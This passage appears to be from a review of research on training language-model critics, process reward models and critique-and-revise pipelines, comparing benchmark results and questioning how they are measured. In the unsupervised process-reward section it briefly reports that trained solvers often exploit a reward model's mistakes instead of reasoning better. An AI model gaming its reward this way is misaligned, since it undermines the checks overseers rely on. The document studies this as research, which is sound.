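The critics of 2023 and 2024 are now of historical interest. Meta's 7-billion-parameter Shepherd (2023) was trained on human feedback, some of it from online forums. Auto-J and UltraCM were trained to imitate critiques written by GPT-4. On CriticEval, these two scored about the same as the much larger Llama-2-70B, but Llama-2 was a weak baseline. *Training Language Models to Critique with Multi-Agent Feedback* (Lan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), from the CriticEval team, later compared them with newer general models while testing the team's own method, MultiCritique.

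| Critic | Trained as a critic | Verdicts, ordinary F1 | Written feedback, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraCM-13B | Yes | 59.4 | 4.12 |
| Auto-J-13B | Yes | 67.4 | 4.21 |
| MultiCritique-7B | Yes | 75.7 | 6.07 |
| Qwen2-7B | No | 45.7 | 5.47 |
| Llama-3-8B | No | 70.7 | 5.04 |
| Llama-3-70B | No | 76.8 | 7.05 |
| Qwen2-72B | No | 75.9 | 7.83 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | No | 78.8 | 7.90 |

Llama-3-8B, a newer and smaller general model, beat Auto-J and UltraCM on both measures. The verdict scores come from Lin and colleagues' CriticBench, where a critic that rejects every answer scores about 68%. Both Auto-J and UltraCM scored below that.

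MultiCritique had four general models each list the flaws in a response. GPT-4 then graded these criticisms, discarded the bad ones and merged the rest into one critique. A 7-billion-parameter model was trained on 32,100 of these critiques, then with reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded outputs more likely. The reward came from a second model trained on pairs of better and worse critiques. The resulting critic nearly matched the 70-billion-parameter models on verdicts, but its written feedback was clearly worse. GPT-4 graded that feedback and had also helped write the training data, so any bias in the grading probably favored the trained critic.

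Better verdicts didn't always come with better critiques. When Lan and colleagues trained the same starting model on Auto-J's data instead, its verdict score rose from 24.7 to 67.8, but the score for its written feedback fell from 3.73 to 3.56. The low initial verdict score suggests that the model had rejected few answers or had often failed to give a readable verdict. Training on Auto-J's data may mainly have taught it to reject more answers.

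OpenAI trained CriticGPT for a narrower task, finding bugs in code written by ChatGPT. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese et al., 2024) describes the training. Contractors inserted bugs into programs and described them, and OpenAI then used other people's ratings of the model's critiques to guide reinforcement learning. On code with naturally occurring errors, raters preferred model-written critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. The models caught more bugs than paid human reviewers but also reported bugs that did not exist. People working with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones. These results compare a critic with human reviewers, so they don't show how much the special training added to a strong general model.

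### How DeepCritic was trained

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DeepCritic*, started with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. When it criticised a solution, this model tended to repeat the solution's reasoning and then approve it. The team trained it to check each step more thoroughly:

1. A larger general model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, read solutions from PRM800K, where people had labelled each step. It criticised one step at a time and stopped at the first wrong one.
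2. The same large model wrote a second critique of each step. It either checked the step by another method or looked for faults in its first critique.
3. The team kept a solution only if the second critiques agreed with the human labels on every step. The large model then merged the two critiques of each step into one. This produced about 4,500 critiques of whole solutions.
4. The 7-billion-parameter model learned to imitate these critiques.
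5. In reinforcement learning, it criticised more solutions and got a reward of 1 for each right answer on the first-error task and 0 for each wrong one.

The second critique in step 2 caught 565 wrong steps that the first had passed as correct, out of 4,100 wrong steps in the final data.

For step 5 the team tried two sources of labels: 40,700 examples with human labels from PRM800K, and 14,200 examples whose steps were labelled without human work. The labels in the second set came from a model's continuations of each solution, as with Math-Shepherd. The first error was marked at the point after which no continuation reached the right answer, provided that most continuations from the earlier steps had.

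The table gives balanced F1 on the first-error task. The first column averages all six of the team's test sets, and the second averages only the four that make up ProcessBench.

| Critic | Six test sets | ProcessBench |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the starting model | 34.1 | 32.7 |
| DeepCritic-7B after imitation | 54.1 | 52.4 |
| DeepCritic-7B after reinforcement, automatic labels | 63.5 | 61.9 |
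| DeepCritic-7B after reinforcement, human labels | 67.1 | 66.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 50.7 | 49.5 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 54.6 | 52.4 |
| GPT-4o | 58.2 | 58.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 63.4 | 61.3 |

After imitation alone, the small DeepCritic model matched the 72-billion-parameter model that wrote its training data, and reinforcement learning then raised its score above GPT-4o's. But DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (last row), a reasoning model of the same size with no critic training, tied with the version of DeepCritic that used automatic labels.

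The reward depends only on the step number, so a critic can earn it with a bad reason. This seems to have happened in the example that Yang and colleagues use to show the improvement. The problem is to find the least perfect square that is the sum of four consecutive positive even integers. The solution lets x be the smallest integer, writes the sum as 4x + 12 = y², and claims that y − 2 and y + 2 must both be divisible by 4. The untrained model accepts this step. DeepCritic rejects it, which matches the team's label, but its stated reason is that y only has to be even.

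But the claim is true. If y = 2k, then x = k² − 3, and because x is even, k must be odd. So y − 2 = 2(k − 1) and y + 2 = 2(k + 1) are both multiples of 4. In the smallest case, 6 + 8 + 10 + 12 = 36, so y = 6, y − 2 = 4 and y + 2 = 8. DeepCritic's objection did not account for x being even. A critic could still fault the step for omitting this justification, but DeepCritic did not raise that objection.

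### Rewarding corrections as well as verdicts

One way to discourage empty critiques is to check whether they lead to a correct solution. SCRIT, the method in *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025), does this when training Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct on its own critiques. The model receives a correct reference solution, criticises another solution to the same problem, and ends the critique with a correction. It then judges that correction without the reference, and SCRIT keeps the critique as training data only if the correction passes. The critic gets no reference during the final training or in use.

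SCRIT does not need a stronger model to write critiques, but it does need problems with known answers. It also produces the least training data for the hardest problems, where critics most need to improve. About 92% of the critiques of grade-school solutions passed the check, compared with 27% for olympiad problems.

SCRIT's training raised its base model's average balanced F1 from 37.8 to 45.0, while o1-mini scored 58.9 on the same tests. These scores are lower than DeepCritic's partly because the critic also had to supply a proper correction. The RefCritic paper later compares SCRIT's strict scores with other critics' ordinary scores, which makes SCRIT look much worse than its untrained base model, although SCRIT clearly outperformed that model in its own tests.

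Tang and colleagues also tried training on planted errors, an idea they took from CriticGPT. As the training data grew, the resulting critic got worse at producing corrections, and its error-finding was unstable. A model had planted these errors, which were mostly simple arithmetic slips and confused variables, whereas people planted the errors used to train CriticGPT. The result is therefore weaker evidence about CriticGPT's method than about imitations that use model-planted errors.

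*RefCritic* (Tang, Xiang and colleagues, 2025; a different team from SCRIT's) made corrections part of the critic's reward. It first trained the critic on about 10,000 critiques written by a larger reasoning model, which raised the share of correct verdicts on one model's answers to the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) from 51.8% to 80.6%. However, the model being judged solved only about 14% of the problems, so rejecting every answer would have scored about 86%. The critiques often reached the right verdict through faulty reasoning, and they barely helped the model that wrote the answers.

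The team then used this reward:

reward = verdict score + λ × share of corrected answers that are right

The verdict score is 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one. The second term counts only when the critic has correctly rejected a flawed solution. The author model then uses the critique to make eight attempts at a correction. Because generating corrections takes a lot of compute, λ was 0 for the first 600 training steps, so only verdicts counted. It was 1 for the last 300 steps.

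RefCritic was trained without labels for individual steps, but its critiques became specific enough for another model to identify the first wrong step from them. On ProcessBench, the version built on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct rose from 49.7 to 68.0, and the version built on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a reasoning model, rose from 68.8 to 77.1.

*Critique-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that rewarding a critic only for the final correction distorts its verdicts. When the reward was 1 for a right final answer and 0 for a wrong one, the critic became too cautious and left many errors unflagged. When the reward was changed to 1 for turning a wrong answer into a right one but only 0.2 for keeping a right answer right, the critic objected too often and turned right answers into wrong ones.

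Here is a hypothetical example of how this can happen. Suppose a critic thinks an answer is equally likely to be right or wrong. If the critic objects, the author fixes a wrong answer 30% of the time and makes a right one wrong 40% of the time.

| Reward | Expected reward for accepting | Expected reward for objecting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for a right final answer | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 1 for a fixed answer, 0.2 for a preserved one | 0.10 | 0.21 |

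The critic has the same knowledge in both rows, but the first reward trains it to accept answers and the second trains it to object to them. Neither directly rewards it for identifying which answers are wrong.

Xi and colleagues therefore trained the critic in two stages. The first rewards only the verdict. The second rewards the corrected answer, but keeps a smaller reward for the verdict and penalizes the critic for moving far from its first-stage behavior. On competition problems, a 3-billion-parameter critic's verdicts were right 66.5% of the time after imitation training, 78.7% after the first stage and 82.8% after the second. Without the verdict reward and the penalty, accuracy fell slightly during the second stage, to 77.7%.

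These figures are plain accuracies, so they should be compared with the score a critic would get by accepting every solution. On grade-school problems, that baseline is 75.7%, the share that the 7-billion-parameter model that wrote the solutions got right. A critic trained only by imitation did little better, with 79.4% of its verdicts correct, while the two-stage critic reached 90.4%. That is a real gain, but the main comparison is with other training methods, not with larger general models.

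### Process reward models with few labels or none

Process reward models also usually need labelled steps, but Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, trained one without labels or known answers, using probabilities that a language model already assigns. They put a plus or minus sign after each step of a solution and read off the model's probability for each sign.

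Suppose a solution has three steps and the model gives the plus sign probabilities of 90%, 80% and 30%. The score for an error at step 3 is the probability of plus, plus, minus:

0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.50

An error at step 1 scores 0.10, an error at step 2 scores 0.18, and no error scores 0.22. Step 3 is therefore the most plausible first error.

The team added joint scoring, which puts many solutions in one long text so that the proposed labels for earlier solutions serve as examples for later ones. It then trained a process reward model, built on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, to choose the labels with the best joint score. Joint scoring sometimes favored giving every solution the same label, and the team had to correct for this.

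On ProcessBench, the trained model averaged 48.4, against 37.2 for the same Qwen model scoring each solution separately. The gains were largest on the two olympiad-level parts, at about 13 points each. But that baseline writes no critique, and RefCritic reports that Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct scored 49.7 when asked to criticise the solutions in words. The new training therefore made up for the lack of a written critique but added nothing beyond that, though a process reward model takes much less compute to run.

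Gadetsky and colleagues concede that their model may be worse than the best supervised ones at locating errors, but argue that this matters little in practice. When choosing the best of eight answers, their model averaged 60.1% accuracy, compared with 60.0% to 60.8% for supervised models. But this test hardly separates models that find errors well from those that don't, since Math-Shepherd, one of the weakest models on ProcessBench, scored 60.4%.

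The team also used the unsupervised model as a reward for training solvers, which often learn to exploit a reward model's mistakes instead of reasoning better. Training a 7-billion-parameter mathematics solver collapsed within 50 steps with a reward model trained on human labels, but ran to the end with the unsupervised one. The team can't yet fully explain the difference.

A method from September 2026 uses a few human labels instead of none. Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, trained a model with 4 billion parameters on a fifth of PRM800K, plus many solutions labelled only by their outcome. For each step it estimates the chance that the step breaks sound reasoning and the chance that it repairs an earlier mistake:

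chance that the reasoning is sound now = (chance it was sound before × chance the step doesn't break it) + (chance it was unsound before × chance the step repairs it)

This suits reasoning models, which often detect a mistake and go back. It also links every step to the final outcome, so the model can learn about earlier steps from a label on the outcome. Gan and colleagues report that their model outperformed a 7-billion-parameter process reward model from the Qwen team by 5.6% when guiding a search for solutions and by 2.1% when training solvers. Neither result measures how often the model finds the first error.

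### A small critic for coding agents

*Steer, Don't Solve* tests trained critics on longer tasks. A coding agent tries to resolve a reported problem in a real software project. Every 5 or 10 steps, a critic reads the record so far, names any serious mistakes, such as repeating a failed command, and gives a sentence or two of advice without writing code. Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters learned to do this by imitating Claude Opus 4.6. The 4-billion-parameter critic was then trained further on pairs of its own better and worse critiques.

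The table gives the share of 500 tasks solved on SWE-Bench Verified, a collection of problems from Python projects.

| Coding agent | No critic | Untrained 4B critic | Trained 4B critic | Trained 8B critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 8.8 | 10.2 | 14.4 | 13.8 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 20.0 | 20.2 | 26.2 | 25.2 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 3.0 | 6.8 | 14.8 | 13.0 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 21.6 | 29.8 | 35.8 | 37.6 |
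| gpt-oss-120B | 20.4 | 16.8 | 34.8 | 31.4 |
| o3-mini | 19.0 | 20.4 | 28.2 | 29.4 |

Some of the improvement comes from having any critic at all. Without a critic, gpt-oss-20B submitted work in only 58% of its tasks. With the untrained critic, which also reminded it when it was running out of steps, it submitted work in 99%. The fairer measure of training's effect is therefore the gap between the untrained and trained 4-billion-parameter critics, which ranges from 4 to 18 percentage points.

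Training also taught the critics to produce usable output. The untrained 8-billion-parameter critic followed the required format in 43.4% of its critiques, and 19.3% contained invented commands. After training, 85.8% followed the format and none contained invented commands. The untrained critic's judgement was also poor. Of the 354 errors it reported, 330 were that the agent had not checked its work, and it usually advised running the tests. The experiment doesn't show how much of the gain in solved tasks comes from better format and how much from better advice.

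The small critics performed worse than Claude Opus 4.6, the large general model they learned from. With Opus as the critic, Qwen3-32B solved 26.8% of tasks and Qwen3-Next-80B solved 38.2%, about 12 points more than with either trained critic. A likely reason, based on a review of 132 critiques, is that only 29% of the small critic's advice after imitation training was both correct and specific, compared with 67% of Opus's. Most of the rest pointed in the right direction but was too vague.

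Price is the better argument for the small critic. The agent and the 8-billion-parameter critic together cost 3 to 4 cents per task, compared with 17 to 27 cents with Opus. For Qwen3-Next-80B, adding the small critic lowered the total cost from 8 cents to 3 because the agent finished in fewer steps.

### Whether small trained critics beat large general ones

The claim that models trained as critics outperform general models rests mainly on mathematics benchmarks, where DeepCritic and RefCritic scored higher than GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B. But neither team's ProcessBench comparison includes o1-mini, which scored 87.9 in the original ProcessBench tests, more than 10 points above the best RefCritic model. RefCritic and o1-mini both reason at length, while GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B mostly don't, so comparing RefCritic with those two doesn't separate the effect of critic training from the effect of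 reasoning.

RefCritic's two versions help separate these effects. Critic training took the ordinary Qwen2.5-14B model to 68.0, while the reasoning model of the same size scored 68.8 before any critic training. During reinforcement learning, the ordinary model's critiques also grew from about 500 tokens to 3,500, close to the reasoning model's average of about 3,000 at the start of that stage. Much of the ordinary model's gain may therefore come from learning to reason at length, which other models learn from general training.

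Critic training still improved the reasoning model by 8 points. It also lengthened the model's critiques from about 3,000 tokens to 8,000, and no model without critic training was tested with a similar token budget.

Longer critiques also take more computing, which is roughly proportional to the model's size times the number of tokens it writes. By that measure, a 14-billion-parameter critic that writes 3,500 tokens needs about a third more computing than a 72-billion-parameter one that writes 500. In a comparison by Yang and colleagues that narrows the difference in effort, each model takes a majority vote over eight critiques, and DeepCritic's lead over the untrained reasoning model of its size shrinks from 3.7 points to 0.6.

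Even the order of the critics depends on who ran the test. The figures below are ProcessBench averages.

| Critic | In the DeepCritic paper | In the RefCritic paper |
|---|---|---|
| DeepCritic-7B | 66.3 | 65.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, untrained as a critic | 61.3 | 67.5 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 52.4 | 60.2 |

DeepCritic's score hardly changed, but both general models gained 6 to 8 points, and the small reasoning model overtook DeepCritic. One likely reason for the gains is that the RefCritic team had another model read each critique and pick out the step number. This would help general models that find the error but report it badly, and do little for a critic that has already learned the format. If so, part of DeepCritic's original lead came from following instructions. DeepCritic still beat the 72-billion-parameter model by 5 points in Tang and colleagues' table.

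SCRIT isolates the effect of model size better because it uses the same training method and scoring for several Qwen2.5 models of different sizes.

| Qwen2.5 model | Before critic training | After critic training |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | – | 29.9 |
| 32 billion | 35.8 | 41.5 |
| 72 billion | 37.8 | 45.0 |

With this method, training as a critic could make up for a moderate difference in size but not a tenfold difference. The trained 32-billion-parameter model outperformed a general model more than twice its size, but the trained 7-billion-parameter model scored well below the general 72-billion-parameter model.

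Trained critics may also benefit from test problems that resemble their training data. DeepCritic's best version trained on the training split of PRM800K, and one of its six test sets is PRM800K's test split. PRM800K's problems come from MATH, which also supplies one of ProcessBench's four parts. Replacing automatic labels with human ones from PRM800K raised DeepCritic's score by 7 points on that part and by 3 to 4 points on the other three. Overlap would produce this pattern, although the human-labelled set was also nearly three times larger. The version with automatic labels avoids only part of the problem, since it trained on grade-school, competition and olympiad problems much like those in the test.

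Trained critics have mixed results on unfamiliar work. RefCritic was trained only on mathematics but also helped the 14-billion-parameter reasoning model on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. A majority vote over that model's answers was right 61.6% of the time without a filter, 60.6% when the untrained model filtered them first, and 65.1% when RefCritic did. Filtering with RefCritic also raised the majority-vote accuracy of QwQ-32B, a stronger solver, by 1.5 points on AIME problems, compared with 0.4 points when QwQ-32B filtered its own answers.

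Trained critics improved results less on unfamiliar tasks that were harder for the model being critiqued. With Xi and colleagues' critic, a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 80.3% to 89.7% on simple word problems outside the training set, but only from 19.4% to 21.4% on university-level questions about theorems. With a critic trained only by imitation, the model reached 20.5% on the theorem questions. The 8-billion-parameter critic from *Steer, Don't Solve* was trained only on Python projects. On 300 tasks in other programming languages, it raised the share solved from 9.7% to 11.7% for one agent and from 1.3% to 3.3% for another, or about six more tasks each.

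None of these tests comes close to checking a frontier model's olympiad proofs. The closest evidence comes from Hard2Verify, where the scores of process reward models fell steeply, but it did not test critics such as DeepCritic and RefCritic. A critic trained on the obvious errors of small models may have learned little about the subtle errors that stronger models make.

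## Whether a larger critic leads to better corrections

People often want a critique to help them improve the work, so some benchmarks score a critique by the correction it leads to. Tang and colleagues used the same idea in RefCritic's training reward. Scored this way, larger critics usually do only slightly better than small ones. This small gap is weak evidence about how well small critics find errors, because the score also depends on the reviser, the model that makes the correction.

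### What a correction score mixes together

For questions with a right answer, the score works like this:

accuracy after revision = a × k + (1 − a) × r

Here a is the share of answers that were right at the start, k is the share of right answers that stay right, and r is the share of wrong answers that become right. A wrong answer may become right because the critic found the mistake, but the reviser may also have noticed it on its own or solved the problem from scratch.

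A good critique can also fail to produce a correction. On BIG-Bench Mistake, most of PaLM 2's wrong answers stayed wrong even when it was given the location of the first mistake. Revision can also make results worse. In Lin and colleagues' CriticBench, most models changed more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

Early models struggled to revise text even when the advice was very simple. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (2023) tested whether GPT-3 models could remove up to three specified words from a sentence. Only the largest models, with 175 billion parameters, did so with any real success.

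In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested stronger revisers with nearly ideal feedback. GPT-4.1 mini was given the correct answer, and sometimes a full solution, and wrote feedback that did not reveal the answer. The revisers, which included Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 4, could try again up to ten times. All of them stopped improving below the accuracy the team estimated they would reach if they used all the feedback. On the 2024 AIME problems, even the best fell 15 to 25 points short.

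The team sorted Claude's remaining failures on four question sets. It attributed 63% to 100% of them to the reviser, depending on the set, and most of the rest to poor feedback. The team calls the reviser's failures "resistance", but some of these problems may have been too hard for the reviser even with a hint. Either way, a better critic could not have fixed most of the remaining failures.

### RealCritic

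In RealCritic (January 2025), the critic is also the reviser. Tang and colleagues took problems from five mathematics collections, ranging from grade-school to olympiad level, and three sets of multiple-choice questions, mostly about science. Each model worked in three ways:

- In self-critique, it solved a problem, criticised its own solution and corrected it.
- In cross-critique, it criticised and corrected solutions that other models had written. There were 2,093 of these, about half of them correct.
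- In repeated critique, it went through several rounds of either kind.

In one example, Dennis and Edward each take 48 minutes to mow a lawn, and Shawn takes 24. The question is how many lawns they can mow together in two hours. The first solution rounds Dennis's and Edward's 2.5 lawns down to 2 each, adds Shawn's 5 and gets 9. The critique points out that the three work together, so the half-lawns count, and the corrected answer is 10.

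The team deliberately made the cross-critique items hard. When several models had answered a question wrongly, it used the strongest model's solution. When several had answered correctly, it used the weakest model's, which was more likely to contain a doubtful step. The critic had to keep the steps before the first error and continue from there. In a sample of 100 critiques, 98 followed the required procedure.

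The models are now of historical interest. The table gives average accuracy over the eight tasks.

| Model | Solving directly | After self-critique | After cross-critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 56.0 | 51.7 | 55.8 |
| GPT-4o | 58.6 | 54.1 | 55.1 |
| Mistral Large | 58.9 | 57.1 | 61.0 |
| o1-mini | 59.3 | 62.6 | 65.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 64.0 | 61.0 | 57.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 67.6 | 62.5 | 58.7 |

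A model that changed nothing would score about 50% on cross-critique. The highest scorer, o1-mini, was also the only model that improved its own answers on average. Tang and colleagues stress that older models with similar problem-solving scores were much worse critics.

The self-critique result is weaker than it looks because it depends on two tasks. When o1-mini solved the problems directly, it scored 68.1% on ARC, a set of school science questions, and 20.1% on college mathematics, while the other models scored at least 86% and 40%. Self-critique raised o1-mini to about their level on both tasks, so many of its first answers may have failed for a trivial reason, such as their format. On the remaining tasks, self-critique lowered its average score by 2.9 points.

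The average solving scores also don't show differences between tasks. The four largest leads o1-mini had over GPT-4o in cross-critique were on the four tasks where it was the better solver. But Qwen2.5-Math-72B solved more of the competition problems from MATH than o1-mini did (86.9% against 81.3%) and still scored 12 points lower on cross-critique of solutions to them. So solving ability doesn't explain all of o1-mini's advantage.

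Most of the models damaged many correct answers. After cross-critique, Qwen2.5-72B scored 26.8% on GPQA, the graduate-level science questions. On a separate set of wrong solutions, it fixed 16.3% of the GPQA answers. If the wrong solutions in the two sets were equally hard to fix, the formula implies that the model kept about 37% of the right answers.

Further rounds seldom helped the older models. Three of them, Llama, Mistral Large and Qwen2.5-Math, got steadily worse, while o1-mini kept most of its advantage. At the start of each new round, the model was asked whether it was sure of its critique and told to produce a new analysis, which may have led models to abandon correct conclusions.

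### Changing one model at a time

RealCritic uses the same model as critic and reviser, so its scores can't separate the two skills. In *Asymmetric Capacity Allocation in Self-Refinement Pipelines*, Yang, Harris and colleagues (2026) assigned the roles of author, critic and reviser to separate models. They changed the size of one model at a time and kept the other two at the largest size in the family. The Qwen3 models ranged from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and the Gemma 3 models from 1 to 27 billion.

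The five tasks were:

- planning a day of meetings, where a plan counts only if it breaks no constraint;
- summarising news articles, scored by how many of the reference highlights the summary covers;
- logic puzzles, scored by the share of cells filled in correctly;
- program optimisation, scored by the share of programs that still work and run faster;
- writing a missing sentence in a short story, with GPT-4 rating how well it fits.

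The table gives the difference between the highest and lowest scores as each model changed size. The differences are in percentage points except for the story task, which uses GPT-4's ratings.

| Task | Family | Author | Critic | Reviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting plans | Qwen3 | 16.0 | 9.0 | 32.0 |
| | Gemma 3 | 24.0 | 8.0 | 34.0 |
| News summaries | Qwen3 | 10.0 | 8.0 | 23.4 |
| | Gemma 3 | 25.1 | 6.3 | 16.8 |
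| Logic puzzles | Qwen3 | 8.7 | 3.9 | 13.4 |
| | Gemma 3 | 27.6 | 5.8 | 17.5 |
| Program optimisation | Qwen3 | 28.0 | 4.0 | 50.0 |
| | Gemma 3 | 37.5 | 5.0 | 17.0 |
| Story sentence | Qwen3 | 2.8 | 0.6 | 5.6 |
| | Gemma 3 | 2.5 | 0.6 | 4.4 |

The critic's size mattered least in every row. The reviser's size mattered most with Qwen3, but with Gemma 3 the author's size mattered more on three of the five tasks.

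Much of the reviser's effect comes from small revisers making good drafts worse. In the main Qwen3 experiment, 12 of the 30 combinations of task and reviser size produced worse results than the author's first draft. On program optimisation, every reviser with 8 billion parameters or fewer lowered the score. Yang and colleagues read 50 cases in which the 0.6-billion-parameter reviser made a draft worse. In 41 of them, the critique was not misleading, but the reviser also changed parts that were already correct. In the other nine, it followed bad advice that the 32-billion-parameter reviser had ignored.

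Even the smallest critic, Qwen3-0.6B, led to better revisions than no critique. Averaged over different sizes of author or reviser, the gain ranged from 3.7 points on story sentences to 11.1 on program optimisation. On every task except news summaries, adding this critic made more difference than changing the critic's size did.

### Why the critic's size mattered so little

One possible reason is that large and small critics wrote critiques of similar quality. Yang and colleagues graded samples of 50 critiques by hand on a five-point scale, where 5 meant complete and correct, 3 meant imperfect but not misleading, and 1 meant fundamentally wrong. On the logic puzzles, 70% of critiques from the 32-billion-parameter critic scored 3 or higher, compared with 64% of those from the 0.6-billion-parameter critic.

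However, this comparison groups complete critiques with incomplete ones. The team reports that the larger critic's main advantage was finding additional errors. In one meeting plan, both critics identified that a meeting with Ronald was 15 minutes too short, but only the larger one identified that Nancy was unavailable when her meeting began. A plan with either error scores zero, so a reviser using the smaller critic's advice would have to avoid the second error without being told about it.

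Strong revisers can often fix errors without feedback. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, had a model plant errors in answers to 500 difficult user requests, such as swapping cause and effect or leaving out a crucial detail. Gemini 3 Flash fixed 86.3% of the errors when asked only to improve the answer, and 95.6% when also given feedback about the error. Qwen3-8B fixed 42.7% without feedback and 77.9% with it. Gemini 3 Flash had also planted the errors, which may have made them easier for it to spot.

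We can use these figures to estimate roughly how much a better critic could add, assuming that a critic finds a random share of the errors and gives advice as useful as the feedback in this experiment.

| Reviser | No critic | Critic finds 40% | Critic finds 80% | Feedback on every error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 86.3% | 90.0% | 93.7% | 95.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.7% | 56.8% | 70.9% | 77.9% |

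Doubling the share of errors the critic finds adds less than 4 points with the strong reviser and 14 with the weak one. The real difference would probably be smaller, because the errors a critic finds most easily are often ones the reviser would have fixed anyway.

This can't fully explain Yang and colleagues' results, because the smallest critic would not have helped at all if the revisers had found every error themselves. Its critiques may have worked partly by warning the revisers that something was wrong, but the team did not test a generic or irrelevant critique. The critic's size also mattered little when the largest model in the experiment had only 8 billion parameters. A reviser of that size probably misses more errors by itself, but it may also make less use of good advice.

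The results therefore don't show that a 0.6-billion-parameter model finds errors nearly as well as one with 32 billion, because a critic could find twice as many errors and barely change the final score. The missed errors would still matter to someone who relies on the critic to decide whether to trust a piece of work. The score also doesn't measure the critic's catch rate or acceptance rate, and its false alarms may not affect the score if a strong reviser ignores them.

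The set-up may also have reduced the advantage of large critics. The experiments left out the hardest meeting-planning problems and puzzles, and limited every output to 700 tokens, which leaves little room for the long reasoning that has helped critics elsewhere.

### Small critics that help larger models

For scalable oversight, the most useful case is a weak critic that improves a stronger model's work. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this with two pairs of models. Phi-4-mini (3.8 billion parameters) criticised the answers of Phi-4 (14 billion), and Qwen3-1.7B criticised those of Qwen3-8B. In each pair, the larger model then revised its answers.

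The table shows the share of problems solved with one final answer and the share for which at least one of 16 final answers was right.

| Task | Reviser | One answer, no critic | One answer, small critic | Any of 16, no critic | Any of 16, small critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond, science | Phi-4 | 50.5 | 52.0 | 83.8 | 90.4 |
| IFEval, following instructions | Phi-4 | 61.6 | 72.1 | 77.8 | 90.8 |
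| AIME 2024 and 2025 | Qwen3-8B | 71.7 | 75.0 | 86.7 | 90.0 |

The single-answer gain on AIME is two problems out of 60. The comparison also favors the critic, because each revised answer gave the larger model two attempts. When eight revised answers are compared with 16 fresh ones, which take about as many attempts, the small critic still helped on GPQA (86.4% against 83.8%) and IFEval (88.1% against 77.8%), but not on AIME (85.0% against 86.7%).

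Jin and colleagues did not test revision without a critique, so some of the gain may come from the second attempt alone. They did test bad critiques, where possible choosing one that had turned a right answer into a wrong one and using it for all 16 revisions. With these critiques, the IFEval score was still 88.0%, which kept most of the improvement from normal critiques. The GPQA score was 83.3%, slightly worse than with no critic. The content of the critique therefore seems to have mattered much more for science questions than for following instructions.

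The team also trained larger models to answer as they would after reading a small model's critique. On IFEval, Phi-4's average accuracy rose from 61.6% to 68.7%. On 121 held-out science questions, the Qwen3-4B base model's accuracy rose from 38.2% to a peak of 42.7%, then fell to 39.3%. The training used a critique only if the revised answer was correct and the critique passed a check for usefulness. This requires a way to recognise correct answers, which people may not have for the problems where they most need oversight.

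### Advice that a small reviser can't follow

A larger critic may write better advice that a small reviser can't carry out. Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, tested this on 1,000 writing tasks by replacing a smaller critic with a larger one while keeping the draft and the reviser the same. gpt-oss-120B rated the quality of each critique and how closely the revision followed it, and the benchmark's evaluator scored the writing. All changes are on a 10-point scale.

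| Reviser | Change of critic | Critique quality | How closely followed | Improvement in the writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 8B to 32B | +0.17 | −0.17 | +0.06 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8B to 32B | +0.13 | −0.22 | +0.09 |
| Qwen3-32B | 8B to 32B | +0.10 | +0.01 | +0.02 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 8B to 70B | +0.32 | +0.04 | +0.13 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8B to 70B | +0.33 | +0.01 | +0.15 |

The two small Qwen revisers followed the larger critic's advice less closely than the smaller critic's, but their writing still improved slightly more. The Llama revisers didn't show the same drop in following advice. Using a larger reviser had more effect than using a larger critic, increasing the improvement by 0.31 to 0.56 points with the same draft and critique.

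In one case, the 8-billion-parameter critic suggested adding a rival to a martial-arts story and giving the mentor a stronger role, and the reviser did most of this. The 32-billion-parameter critic proposed reworking the symbolism, motives, climax, ending and dialogue all at once. Its critique was rated higher (9.00 against 8.33), but the reviser made only isolated changes and scored 3.50 for following the advice, compared with 8.75 for the smaller critic's advice. Kim and colleagues chose this and three similar cases to illustrate the problem, and warn that they are not evidence that smaller critics are generally better. Ambitious advice is harder to follow completely, so a reviser can score low on following it and still improve the work.

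Training a critic for a particular reviser helped more than using a very large general one. An 8-billion-parameter critic earned a reward when its advice identified a real weakness, the reviser followed the advice, and that part of the writing improved. On the benchmark's 100-point scale, this critic's advice improved Qwen3-8B's drafts by 2.78 points, compared with 1.49 for advice from gpt-oss-120B, which did not have this training. Revision without any critique gained 0.97 points, so the much larger critic added only about half a point. Critiques meant for other drafts gained 0.55, so the trained critic's advice helped because it fitted the draft.

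### Larger critics that did help

The benefit of a larger critic also depends on the model family. In *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (Yu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025), five Llama models revised their own answers on question answering, dialogue, summarisation, mathematics and code tasks. The score is the share of revisions that GPT-4 judged better than the original answer, with ties counted as half.

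| Critic | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 72.6 |
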